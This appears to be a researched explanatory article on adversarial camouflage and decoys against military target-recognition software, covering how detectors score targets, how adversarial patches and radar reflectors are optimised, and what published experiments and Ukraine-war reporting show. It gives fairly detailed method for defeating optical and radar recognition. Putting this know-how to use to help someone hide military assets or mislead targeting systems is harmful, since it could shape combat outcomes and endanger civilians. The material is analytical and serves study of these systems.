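# Adversarial camouflage and decoys against military automatic target recognition

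## What automatic target recognition does and how it can be wrong

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and labels possible military targets in sensor data such as photographs, video, thermal images and radar returns. Armed forces use it to search drone footage faster than people can, and some weapons use it on board to steer themselves onto a vehicle or a building. Most current systems are neural networks, which learn to recognise targets from large numbers of labelled images rather than from hand-written rules about what a tank looks like.

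An opponent who expects such software can try to mislead it. Adversarial camouflage is any surface treatment meant to mislead recognition software, whether or not it also misleads people. One form is the adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern computed to make the software err. A decoy is an object or pattern meant to pass for a target that is not there. Armies have long used paint, nets and dummy tanks against human observers. Researchers and officers disagree about how well disguises aimed at software work outside the laboratory, and about what a weapon does after such a disguise works. The weapon may miss, or it may hit something that is not a valid target.

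### From the sensor to the strike

Recognition is one part of a longer process. A sensor records a scene. The software picks out regions that may hold an object (detection), assigns each a label from a fixed list, and links detections across video frames into a track, so that it treats a moving truck as the same object throughout. Then a person or a program decides what to do, and a strike may follow.

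Human control over this process varies. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range weapons, defines the usual terms. With a human in the loop, the system may find and follow objects, but an operator must order the attack. With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself while an operator watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes.

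Recognition software does different jobs along this chain, one of which is sorting surveillance imagery. Delta, the Ukrainian military's battlefield-management software, has a module that searches live drone video for Russian equipment. In The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026), Danylo Tsvok, who leads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, says it detects roughly 70 percent of enemy hardware and takes about 2.2 seconds per target. The detections go to people, who can pass the target to a strike unit.

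*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, describes a fuller version of the same arrangement. In its scenario, a US force hunts for one valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio signals. Software examines each stream and combines the results, and people then review the positive detections. Reviewers who see only what the software has flagged can reject a false alarm, but they can't catch a target the software missed.

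In an older technique, a cruise missile can compare the view from its camera with stored images of the ground tied to known coordinates. American Tomahawk missiles did this in the 1980s. According to AIN, the Russian Kh-101 missile does the same with a unit of about 20 kilograms built around an Intel 386 processor, and a computer the size of a credit card can now do the job. The missile uses the comparison to find its own position, not to identify the object at the aim point, so repainting a truck there would change very little.

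Drones use lock-on in the last seconds of flight. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a survey of Russian and Ukrainian drones, describes machine vision as software that lets a drone store the image of a target and stay on it even as it moves. The main attraction is resistance to jamming, since the drone no longer needs its radio link for the final approach. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer whose system takes over for the last 500 metres. The pilot selected a moving car, saw a red flash that confirmed the lock and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The simplest trackers don't need to classify the target, because the pilot has already identified it. The Fourth Law's drone also has a neural network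 trained on combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects.

A weapon with a somewhat more powerful computer can also search an area, detect objects and classify them without help. The software's label determines what the weapon attacks only when it works this way.

### What a detector puts out

The usual tool for finding objects in an image is an object detector, a trained model that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a label and a confidence score. The score, commonly between 0 and 1, estimates how likely it is that the box contains an object. In some detectors, part of this score is called "objectness". The model produces many candidate boxes, most with scores near zero, and merges those that overlap. The system then reports or acts on a detection only if its score is above a threshold.

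Suppose a drone films a farmyard that holds a tank, an ambulance and a scrapped boiler. The numbers here are invented.

| Object in the yard | Detector's label | Score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | Tank | 0.81 | Report | Report |
| Ambulance | Armoured vehicle | 0.42 | No report | Report |
| Boiler | Tank | 0.34 | No report | Report |

With the threshold at 0.50, the system reports only the tank. If the crew then covers the tank with a patterned net and its score falls to 0.40, the system reports nothing in the yard, although the detector still puts a box in the right place with the right label. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 recovers the tank, but the system then also reports the ambulance as an armoured vehicle and the boiler as a second tank. The system can no longer report the tank without the ambulance at any threshold, because the ambulance has a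 higher score.

A detection rate such as Tsvok's 70 percent therefore means little without a figure for false alarms, which Tsvok does not give. Any detector will find more tanks at a lower threshold, but it will also mistake more boilers for tanks.

A score of 0.81 can be read as an 81% chance that the detector is right only if someone has checked its scores against images like those it will process in use. That check doesn't apply when an object is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) describes striped trucks on the Russian side, which are an attempt to exploit this weakness.

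### Errors, and what an attacker must know to cause them

The farmyard example includes all three kinds of mistake that a detector can make. A miss, or false negative, is a failure to report a real object. A false target, or false positive, is a report of a military object where there is none, as with the boiler. A wrong label misidentifies a real object, as with the ambulance at the lower threshold. Detectors make all of these errors on their own, but an attacker can also cause them deliberately. A hiding attack causes a miss, a creation attack causes a false target, and a class-swap attack causes a wrong label.

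How easily an opponent can do this depends partly on what he knows. In a white-box attack, he knows everything about the model, including the value of every parameter, and can calculate which changes to an image will degrade its performance most. In a black-box attack, he knows nothing about the model, so he builds a substitute, designs his attack against that, and hopes it also works on the real one. Zhang and colleagues point out that a real adversary will probably have partial knowledge, and they measured how much each increase in knowledge helped the attacker.

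Their test model classified small photographs from CIFAR-10, a public collection of images of everyday subjects, with 73 percent accuracy. A white-box attack cut that to 8 percent. Accuracy fell to 10 percent when the attacker had the training data and the network's design but not its parameters. It fell to 16 percent when the attacker had the data but guessed the design wrong, and to 15 percent when the attacker knew the design but used home-made data. A black-box attacker, who had neither the data nor the design, reduced accuracy to 18 percent, or to 20 percent when the attacker's substitute model was trained on blurred images.

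Keeping the model secret gave the defender an advantage of about ten percentage points. That figure is not a safe estimate for a tank, because Zhang and colleagues altered the pixels of digital images directly, and their model gave one label to a whole picture instead of searching a landscape for objects. They also warn that results will differ from case to case. But the experiment does show that an attack can succeed even when the attacker has never seen the model.

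### From error to outcome

Each of these errors can have different consequences on the ground. A system fails safe if its error leads the weapon to hold fire and harms nobody. It fails dangerously if the error leads to a strike on people or objects that should not be struck. A wasted strike, on a decoy or empty ground, falls between the two because it uses up a munition but harms nobody.

Misses can be dangerous, as false targets can. If a weapon needs a detection before it can attack, missing a tank spares the tank. But if the software detects the tank and misses an ambulance parked beside it, the weapon dives at the tank and the blast reaches the ambulance too. Had the software detected the ambulance, a program or an operator checking for protected vehicles near the aim point would have had a reason to stop the attack.

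The harm from a false target also depends on the circumstances. A dummy tank in an empty field draws a wasted strike, but one next to an occupied house may get the occupants killed. In a surveillance system, the first effect is extra work, and Zhang and colleagues treat decoys mainly as a way to overwhelm the people who review detections. Wrong labels can let a tank escape if the software labels it a bus, or lead to an attack on a bus labelled as a tank.

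Lock-on can also fail after a target is chosen. The Institute for the Study of War cites footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet, a Russian drone that dives into its target, locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The malfunction only wasted a strike if nobody was near the debris, but it would have endangered anyone sheltering behind it.

### How much fielded weapons decide for themselves

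This matters for weapons only to the extent that software chooses the target, and most of the public evidence on that comes from Ukraine. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side had used AI drones at scale. The machine-vision drones then in use could not tell targets apart without a person, and they performed inconsistently. After almost two years of tests, one Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise a target at 500 metres. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, likewise found that such systems typically did not find, select and engage targets on their own.

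The Institute's survey contained one exception. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day, in test groups of two to six, that selected their own targets and could strike without an operator's approval. By 2026, CSIS judged in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat, the V2U drone. Ukrainian technicians who took apart captured V2Us found enough computing power to run recognition software and none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone.

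Hardware is better evidence of automatic guidance than video. The Lancet's maker says it has hit fast-moving naval drones, which might suggest automatic guidance, but Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the footage looked more like a human pilot's. The documented Lancet routine also relies on people. A scout drone sends video to a ground station, where operators select the target and send coordinates and images to the munition.

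The best-documented case of autonomous targeting by a weapon is from July 6, 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that the drone belonged to a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the wreckage of such drones, but no antennas for contact with an operator. They believe operators sent the drone towards the station and left its software to select the exact aim point, probably the propane tanks.

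DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) rightly notes that a missing antenna is weak evidence of target recognition, because a drone can fly to preset coordinates with decades-old technology. The onboard computer is not conclusive either, because a drone would also need one to navigate by matching terrain images. The main evidence is the drone's unencrypted code, which Ukrainian officials said showed the objects it had been trained to attack. Ukraine is a party to the war, but the officials' account is specific and consistent with the earlier V2U findings.

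According to DroneXL, the drone failed to get round an apartment building, crashed into a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering there. The software may have identified the propane tanks correctly, so it isn't clear that a recognition error caused the deaths.

Most drones still did not work this way. Until then, Meduza reports, both armies had used machine vision at scale only for the final lock-on, after an operator had chosen the target. The Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas wrote in the same month that remote operators still flew the drones on the battlefield. In October, The Fourth Law told NPR that people select the targets for its drones. Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

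Removing the operator's confirmation is the remaining step, and technically it is a small one. AIN argues that existing hardware and software can already search an area and attack what they find. It also argues that a force with enough cheap weapons could tolerate a 25 percent error rate, because numbers would make up for the errors. That calculation includes the attacker's wasted munitions but not what those weapons might hit by mistake.

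## How patterns and decoys mislead a recognition system

To train a neural network, a program repeatedly shows it labelled images, measures the error in its output with a formula called the loss, and shifts the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, describe an attack on a detector as the reverse of this process, in which the attacker changes the image and leaves the parameters alone. Both processes use the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each parameter or pixel value would raise or lower the loss.

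Attackers use a program to compute an adversarial patch. The program typically starts from random colours and makes thousands of small changes, each chosen to increase the detector's error.

### The objective

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector that they had trained to find cars from above. Their program looked for the patch P with the lowest value of

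L(P) = max(S) + 0.01 × NPS(P) + 2.5 × TV(P)

S stands for the objectness scores of all candidate boxes in an image containing the patch. NPS penalises unprintable colours, and TV penalises abrupt colour changes. The weights don't rank the terms by importance, since each term has its own scale.

The formula uses the highest score because the detector will report the vehicle if even one box remains above the threshold. Suppose a detector puts three boxes around a tank, with scores of 0.81, 0.60 and 0.55, and reports anything above 0.50. Cutting the two lower scores to zero would more than halve the average, but the detector would still report the tank. Using the maximum makes the program work on lowering the 0.81 score until another box has the highest score, and then on lowering that one.

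The formula doesn't include the threshold, so the attacker doesn't need to know it but can't be sure the patch is good enough to hide the tank. With a lower threshold, the system may detect the tank again, as in the farmyard example.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) describes decals designed for vehicle roofs. The design formula counts only the part of each score above a set value, so the program does no further work on places where the model has already failed.

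The printability penalty is needed because a screen can show colours that ink can't reproduce. It grows with the distance between each colour in the patch and the nearest colour on a list of printable ones. Shrestha and colleagues point out that this list is usually a generic palette, unrelated to the printer being used. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found that the printed colours were about 46 percent less vivid than the requested ones. They then restricted the patch to colours that their printer had actually produced.

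Total variation, the smoothness penalty, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of four pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 contains three jumps. The row 0, 0, 1, 1 has the same amount of black and white but only one jump, so its penalty is a third as large. The penalty therefore favours broad areas of colour over speckle, which printers and cameras reproduce badly.

Patches work less well with too little or too much smoothing. When Woo and Lee gave the smoothing penalty no weight, their patches cut objectness by an average of 33 percent. The cut was 81 percent at a weight of 1, but only 47 percent at a weight of 40, where the pattern had become almost a single colour. They attribute the poor result without smoothing partly to the demands of physical deployment, but that can't be the whole explanation, because this test used edited images, not printed patches. Resizing is a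 more likely cause, because they shrank each image before giving it to the detector, and shrinking blurs speckle much as distance does.

### Random scales, angles and lighting

A patch tuned to one photograph may stop working when the drone moves a few metres. The program therefore pastes the patch into many images, randomly varies its size, rotation, brightness and contrast, and minimises the average loss over all of them. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. Shrestha and colleagues also varied how the ink and the printed surface reflect light.

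In an invented example of this averaging, pattern A gives the vehicle a score of 0.10 from directly above and 0.90 from an angle, while pattern B gives it 0.40 from both. A is much better from above, but the program chooses B because B's average is lower, at 0.40 versus 0.50. With a threshold of 0.50, B hides the vehicle in both views, while A hides it only from above.

The average detection score can also favour the wrong pattern. A pattern that scores 0.05 in three views and 0.95 in a fourth averages 0.275, so it ranks ahead of one that scores 0.30 in all four, even though a drone that circles the vehicle will find it.

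The attacker has to guess which conditions to include when optimising a pattern, and each added condition makes it harder to design one of the same small size that works in all of them. Shrestha and colleagues optimised their decals only on views within 8 degrees of vertical. Woo and Lee added simulated snow, rain, fog and other changes in the scene and concluded that this didn't help, but their figures are mixed. On ordinary test images, the weather-trained patches reduced objectness less than the others did but reduced the detector's overall accuracy more.

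### How much of the pattern reaches the camera

Distance limits all of this. The digital design of a patch consists of small coloured squares called texels, and Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many of them fall within the width of one image pixel:

ρ = Rg / s

R is the number of texels along one side of the patch, s is the length of that side in metres, and g is the width of ground that one image pixel covers, also in metres. Their patch had 256 texels across 2.0 metres, and each pixel covered 0.056 metres, so

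ρ = 256 × 0.056 / 2.0 = 7.17

Each texel is about 8 millimetres wide and each pixel covers 56 millimetres, so one pixel spans a block of roughly seven by seven texels and records something close to their average colour. A fine mixture of black and white squares therefore reaches the detector as grey.

Finer printing doesn't help, because the patch's width in image pixels is s/g, which doesn't depend on R. Doubling R to 512 doubles ρ, but the patch still spans about 36 pixels in the image. Stripes much narrower than 5.6 centimetres would blur together at this resolution, however sharply they were printed. To get more detail through, the attacker needs a larger patch, or the camera has to come closer.

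Shrestha and colleagues blur the patch to match this limit during optimisation, so the program can't rely on detail that the camera will lose. The blur and their limits on colour and design left the program 1,386 values to adjust, compared with almost 200,000 for an unrestricted patch of the same size.

With the simulated camera, 0.056 metres per pixel corresponds to a height of about 40 metres. At 500 metres, the distance at which The Fourth Law's drone takes over from its pilot, each pixel of the same camera would cover 70 centimetres, and the patch would be less than three pixels wide. A seven-metre tank would be only ten pixels long, so the detector would also have little detail from which to recognise the vehicle. As the drone closes in, the vehicle and the pattern both become clearer, and the pattern has to keep misleading the detector at every apparent size. With a longer lens, the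 same changes happen at greater distances.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the loss of detail at a distance. The smoothness penalty tends to produce soft colour gradients. Their program instead groups pixels into flat areas with hard edges, which keep their structure better when the image shrinks, and adjusts both the boundaries and the colours. More areas give the program more freedom to fool the detector but bring back the fine detail that distance removes.

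### Hiding, creating and relabelling

The formula so far describes a hiding attack, but Chow and colleagues show that almost the same procedure works for creation and class-swap attacks. The attacker takes the loss used to train the detector, which measures errors about whether a box holds an object, where the object is and what it is. The attacker then chooses an answer to compare the detector's output with, and either lowers or raises the loss.

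| Attack | Answer used for comparison | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | An empty scene | Lowers the loss |
| Creation | The detector's original output | Raises the loss |
| Class-swap | The original boxes with wrong labels | Lowers the loss |

The creation attack only drives the detector away from its original output. It produces many confident false boxes, probably because most candidate boxes are empty and filling them is an easy way to raise the loss. These boxes could overwhelm a human reviewer, but the attack doesn't put one convincing tank at a chosen spot. To do that, the attacker would have to reward a high objectness score and the label "tank" where the pattern lies.

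A class-swap attack must change an object's label without suppressing its detection. YOLOv3 multiplies objectness by the label's probability to get the final score. The farmyard tank's score of 0.81 could therefore come from an objectness of 0.9 and a "tank" probability of 0.9. To make the system report a bus, the pattern must keep objectness high while shifting probability from "tank" to "bus". If objectness stays at 0.9 but the shift stops halfway, with each label at 0.45, both scores are about 0.41. With a threshold of 0.50, the system then reports nothing, so the failed attack hides the tank.

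By editing images, Chow and colleagues reduced the mean average precision of one version of YOLOv3 from 83 to 0.3 with the hiding attack, to 1.4 with the creation attack and to below 5 with the class-swap attacks. Mean average precision summarizes detection quality on a scale from 0 to 100. But they could alter every pixel in the image, by up to about 3 percent of its range, and calculate a new alteration for each picture, which a tank crew cannot do.

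The "universal" attack is a closer comparison to paint, which stays the same from one frame to the next, because it applies one fixed alteration to every image. It lowered four detectors' scores from between 73 and 83 to between 14 and 46. But the alteration covered the whole image, including sky and ground that no crew could paint.

### Patterns beside the vehicle

A pattern can mislead a detector without touching the vehicle. A detector such as YOLO processes the whole image in one pass, and its score for a box depends partly on what surrounds the box. Cars usually stand on roads or in car parks, with shadows next to them, and a detector trained on such pictures learns to use those cues. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, designed patches that overlapped no object of interest but stopped YOLO from detecting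 a chosen category. Limiting the detector's use of context during training made it more robust.

*CBA* (2023), a paper on detecting aircraft from above, cites earlier findings that patches have more effect when they are larger and closer to the target. Its method fills the background with an adversarial pattern right up to the aircraft's outline and leaves the aircraft uncovered. This would suit a parked aircraft, but the aircraft would lose the protection when it moved.

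Woo and Lee compared a sheet on a car's roof with strips on the ground around three sides of the car, and with strips along two sides only. The three-sided arrangement reduced objectness most in edited images, but the roof sheet generally did better on real cars. Their explanation is that the roof sheet stays aligned with the car as it moves, whereas a small error in laying the strips, or a change in the camera's angle, alters the optimised arrangement. The strips were also only 20 centimetres wide, less than four pixels at the resolution in Shrestha and colleagues' example.

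A patch on a vehicle could work by drawing the model's attention to itself or by weakening the signs of the vehicle underneath. Shrestha and colleagues mapped which parts of the image supported the label "vehicle" and found that their decals worked by weakening those signs.

### Improvised patterns and ordinary decoys

The striped trucks that the Radionavigation Laboratory described rely on a simpler effect, in which paint unlike the detector's training data may lower the score it gives the vehicle. The painters need no model or computer, but without a gradient they can find out which stripes help only by testing them on a similar detector. The stripes may have no effect if the software recognises the truck from its outline, wheels and shadow.

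Comparisons with random patterns come closest to a controlled test of this idea. In Woo and Lee's edited images, a random patch on the roof reduced objectness by 29 percent, while the best computed patch in the same place reduced it by 73 percent. Some of the 29 percent reduction must come simply from covering part of the car. Researchers use a plain or random patch of equal size as a control to separate this effect from that of the pattern.

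Adding something to a vehicle can also make it easier to recognise. One of Shrestha and colleagues' models often missed much of the blank roof of a box truck, and a plain grey square on the roof usually helped it outline the vehicle more accurately. Improvised stripes have one advantage over a small printed patch, which is that they stay visible from much further away because they can be broad and cover the whole truck.

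An ordinary decoy, by contrast, works because it looks familiar to the detector. A good inflatable tank has the outline and proportions that the detector learned from real tanks, so the builder doesn't need to find a flaw in any particular model. The same decoy may fool several detectors and a human reviewer. The builder does need to know which sensor the other side will use. A painted shape may be enough for a daylight camera, but a thermal camera will show a cold tank unless the decoy also gives off heat in the right places.

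A decoy that looks like a tank to the eye can look like something else in a radar image, according to *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys*, published by ICEYE, a company that operates radar satellites. In June 2026 ICEYE and the Danish armed forces examined several kinds of decoy and concealment, including metal decoys built to imitate the radar return of real equipment. The account explains the principle but gives no figures for how often the decoys worked, and ICEYE sells recognition software for such images.

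### Why radar needs different disguises

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. Places that return a strong echo appear bright. The colour of a printed sheet barely affects the echo, so an attacker has to change the reflections. A flat metal plate can look dark if it deflects the pulse away from the radar. Three plates that meet at right angles form a corner reflector, which returns the pulse towards its source from a wide range of directions and appears as a bright point.

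*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) models a vehicle's radar image as a sum of echoes from separate scatterers, such as edges, cylinders and corners. The attacker adds echoes from a few simulated scatterers and uses the gradient to choose their position, strength and type. Across eight networks, one simulated scatterer changed the label in 54 percent of cases on average, and three did so in 87 percent. In one example, a network classified a rocket launcher as a tank with 97 percent confidence.

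These networks assign a label to a picture already centred on a vehicle. They have no label for "no vehicle", so every success in this experiment is a class-swap attack.

Such a result is difficult to reproduce with physical reflectors. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, point out that the 2022 method can place scatterers in the vehicle's radar shadow. No pulse reaches that area, so a real reflector there would return no signal. Earlier attacks also assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction in advance.

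Lemeire and colleagues instead used a program to choose the positions and orientations of a set of corner reflectors that would maximise the classifier's average error over many viewing directions. This is the same idea as averaging over random views of a printed patch. Each reflector gives a strong return over about a quarter of a circle, so covering every direction takes at least four. When the attacker had full knowledge of one network, four reflectors fooled it in 69 percent of simulated cases. Lemeire and colleagues reported that, as of late 2025, nobody had physically demonstrated this kind of attack against SAR.

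Another approach is to weaken the vehicle's echo. In *SAR-AE-SFP*, Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024) divided a 3D model of a vehicle into thousands of small surfaces and moved each one's reflectivity closer to that of the surrounding ground. If a surface has a reflection coefficient of 0.8 and the ground has 0.2, an equal mixture gives 0.5, and the vehicle stands out less. The radar simulator provided no gradient, so they estimated one by changing the coefficients slightly and measuring how the loss changed. This was also a simulation, and it did not identify which coating would give each surface the calculated value.

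A jammer could produce a similar effect by transmitting a signal that alters the echo. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, tested the idea by subtracting a computed pattern from radar images of ships. The detector then missed 41 percent of the ships, up from 4 percent, and its false alarms rose from 0.04 to about one per image. An attack meant to conceal ships can therefore also make the detector report ships that don't exist. The test used no jammer, and a real one would have to match its signal to the radar's closely enough to reproduce the pattern.

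Radar recognition also depends on the background. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) removed the vehicles from test images and found that a network still gave the right label 63.3 percent of the time in one benchmark, evidently from the background alone. When the test scenes differed from the training scenes, removing the background raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. Part of the network's apparent accuracy therefore came from recognizing where each vehicle had stood during data collection. Such a network could misidentify an undisguised vehicle that has moved to new ground.

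Most of these radar attacks also assume more knowledge than a real opponent would have. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) argues that a military attacker will rarely obtain the other side's model or its real radar images. The attacker does know its own vehicles in detail, so it can generate synthetic images of them and use these to train a substitute model. In the paper's comparison, the best average success rate against eleven networks was about 80 percent when the attacker had real training data and about 40 percent with synthetic data alone. Improving the substitute narrowed the gap, but the basic attack still altered pixels in a digital image. An attacker in the field would also need to know the radar's viewing geometry, its operating settings and how the vehicle and the ground around it reflect microwaves.

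## The case that adversarial camouflage works

Some military equipment, such as a transport aircraft, is too large to cover quickly with a net, and its outline may still be recognisable once covered. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) proposed hiding such equipment from detection software instead. Most of them worked at TNO, a Dutch applied-research organisation, and two at the Dutch defence ministry.

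The argument for adversarial camouflage relies on how armies search drone footage. Operators review only what the software has flagged, so the camouflage only has to fool the software. A patch covering a small part of the aircraft may be enough, and the same patch can also work on different types of aircraft. The TNO group concluded that patches were "a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage activities".

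### A small patch on a large aircraft

The group pasted patches onto aircraft in satellite and aerial photographs and ran YOLOv2, the predecessor of YOLOv3, on the results. They used 2,200 images to compute the patterns and another 850 to test them. The small patch was a tenth of the width and height of the box around the aircraft, or 1 percent of its area. For a jet in a box 15 metres square, the patch would be a sheet 1.5 metres square. The large patch was twice as wide and high as the small one. As a comparison, the group pasted patches of random coloured noise of the same sizes in the same places.

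| Patch | Average precision with noise | Average precision with computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Small, on the aircraft | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Large, on the aircraft | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The scores use the same 0-to-100 scale as mean average precision but cover only aircraft. The group treated the detector's output on the unedited images as the correct answer, so an aircraft without a patch scores 100 by definition.

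The small patch gives better evidence than the large one, because a large patch of noise cut the detector's score nearly in half just by covering so much of the aircraft. A small patch of noise lowered the score by 6 points, while a small patch with the computed pattern lowered it by 62. In one image of parked fighter jets, the jets with noise patches mostly scored between 0.45 and 0.78, above the detection threshold of 0.40. Those with computed patches scored between 0.01 and 0.04, apart from one at 0.14. Lowering the threshold enough to detect these jets would probably cause many false alarms.

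Some practical variations did much worse. A small patch in muted colours, less noticeable to people, lost most of its effect. A patch beside the aircraft would be easier to lay out than one on top, but it barely worked. Splitting the small patch into two did not help.

Adhikari and colleagues did not print a patch or put one on a real aircraft. They expected a similar effect in reality because their program had varied the patch's size, angle and contrast, and because printed patches had already hidden people from detectors. This is reasonable, but the people in those tests stood much closer to the camera than an aircraft is to a surveillance drone.

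### Warships and less visible patches

A frigate at sea is even harder to conceal. In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020) assumed that the enemy would see the ship and tried to change how the enemy's software classified it. Most of the group worked at FFI, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. They compared their approach to the dazzle paint of the world wars, which used bold shapes to make a ship's course and speed hard to judge without hiding the ship.

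They used a class-swap attack on classifiers that labelled whole pictures as military or civilian. They marked an area on the ship in each of 500 frigate photographs and trained a second neural network to draw a pattern there that would make the classifier label the picture civilian. The pattern had soft edges and was slightly transparent, to look more like paint. As a control, they filled the same area with a checkerboard or with pieces of cruise-ship photographs. Every classifier still labelled those frigates military, so the computed patterns had an effect that the control patterns did not.

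The results depended heavily on what the attacker knew. One pattern fooled the classifier used to design it on five of six test photographs, but it fooled none of the three classifiers that Løkken and colleagues had trained on a much larger collection of ships. They then designed a pattern against four classifiers at once, with the more modest aim of making them unsure. Each of the four called at least two of the six frigates civilian and at least one military. Such a pattern helps an attacker who can list the likely classifiers, but the group tested it only on the four used to design it and did not paint a ship.

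Another drawback of the bright patches is that people can see them. Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, objected that the TNO patches were conspicuous and that the larger ones extended past the edge of the aircraft. Their program changed the patch to make the detector err more and to bring the patch's colours closer to those of the part of the aircraft underneath.

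They tried this on five photographs of aircraft with Faster R-CNN, another widely used detector. Its average precision for aircraft fell from almost 100 to 6.7. With a plain white or black patch, it was about 69. An ordinary adversarial patch did about as well, at 7.3, but its colours differed from the aircraft's one and a half times as much.

Making the patch still harder to see made it less effective against the detector. In a shorter run, Wise and Plested devoted three of every four changes to reducing visibility. The colour difference fell by about two-thirds, but average precision was 67.6, hardly better for the attacker than the white patch. They also computed a separate patch for each photograph, so their figures don't show how one paint scheme would perform from many angles. They did not print the patches or test them on an unknown detector.

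### Printed patches on real cars

Unlike the TNO group, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed patterns on coated paper, put them on and around real cars, and filmed the cars from above. One design was a sheet for the roof, measuring 1.19 by 0.84 metres. The other used three strips on the ground, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, so that a driver could park inside a pattern laid out in advance without attaching anything to the car.

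The group filmed three cars in two places: a side street, seen from about 40 metres up on the tenth floor of a building, and a car park, seen from a drone at 60 metres. The detector was a YOLOv3 model that they had trained to find cars, and they had full knowledge of it. The table gives the ratio of the average objectness score with the pattern to the average without it, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

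| Car | Setting | Roof sheet | Ground strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Street, parked in sun | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Grey | Street, parked in shade | 0.26 | Not tested |
| Grey | Street, moving | 0.34 | Not tested |
| White | Street, parked in sun | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| White | Street, parked in shade | 0.20 | Not tested |
| White | Street, moving | 0.29 | Not tested |
| Grey | Car park, in sun | 0.51 | Not tested |
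| White | Car park, in sun | 0.75 | Not tested |
| Blue | Car park, in shade | 0.21 | Not tested |

The outdoor test in Woo and Lee's June 2026 paper is the same one Du and colleagues reported. Both papers list the same three car colours, two heights and sheet sizes, and all eleven results and both frame totals are identical. Woo and Lee also cite Du and colleagues in the caption of their outdoor table. The test produced 7,351 frames, or about five minutes of video at 25 frames a second. Neighbouring frames are nearly the same picture, so the evidence amounts to three cars in two places.

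On the side street, the roof sheet cut the score by 66 to 80 percent, and it worked almost as well on moving cars as on parked ones. In edited images of the same street, a random patch on the roof cut the score by only 29 percent, so covering part of the roof is unlikely to explain the outdoor result.

The car park results are less convincing. A random patch added to images of the scene cut the score by 51 percent. The printed patterns cut it by 49 percent on the grey car and 25 percent on the white one, both less than the random patch. Only the blue car showed a larger drop, of 79 percent, but it was in shade and had a lower score to begin with. The comparison is rough because the random patch was tested in edited images and the printed patterns in real ones. Testing a printed random patch outdoors would have settled the matter, but Du and colleagues did not do so.

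Woo and Lee contribute new digital tests on the street images, adding average precision to the objectness figures. The retrained YOLOv3 scored only 56.2 on cars without any pattern, so it was not a strong detector to start with.

| Placement | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Roof | 20.0 | 6.0 |
| Ground, three sides | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| Ground, two sides | 39.7 | 10.9 |

The roof patch cut the detector's score by 50 points, from 56.2 to 6.0. A random patch in the same place cut it by 36 points, and the computed pattern removed most of what was left. The difference between random and computed patterns is largest for the two ground strips, which cover none of the car. Unlike the single square that the TNO group placed beside an aircraft, these strips clearly worked, at least in edited images. Woo and Lee give no outdoor results for the two-strip version.

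### A lower score is not the same as a missed car

The ratio compares average scores, so a ratio of 0.20 does not mean that the detector missed the car in 80 percent of the frames. The detector misses the car in a frame when its score for that frame falls below the threshold.

Suppose the car's score averages 0.90 without a pattern, which is close to the scores Du and colleagues show for several cars, and the threshold is 0.50. A ratio of 0.50 brings the average down to 0.45. If every frame scores 0.45, the system never reports the car. If half the frames score 0.88 and the other half 0.02, the average is the same, but the system reports the car in half the frames. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would make the system report the car in every frame in the first case and would change nothing in the second.

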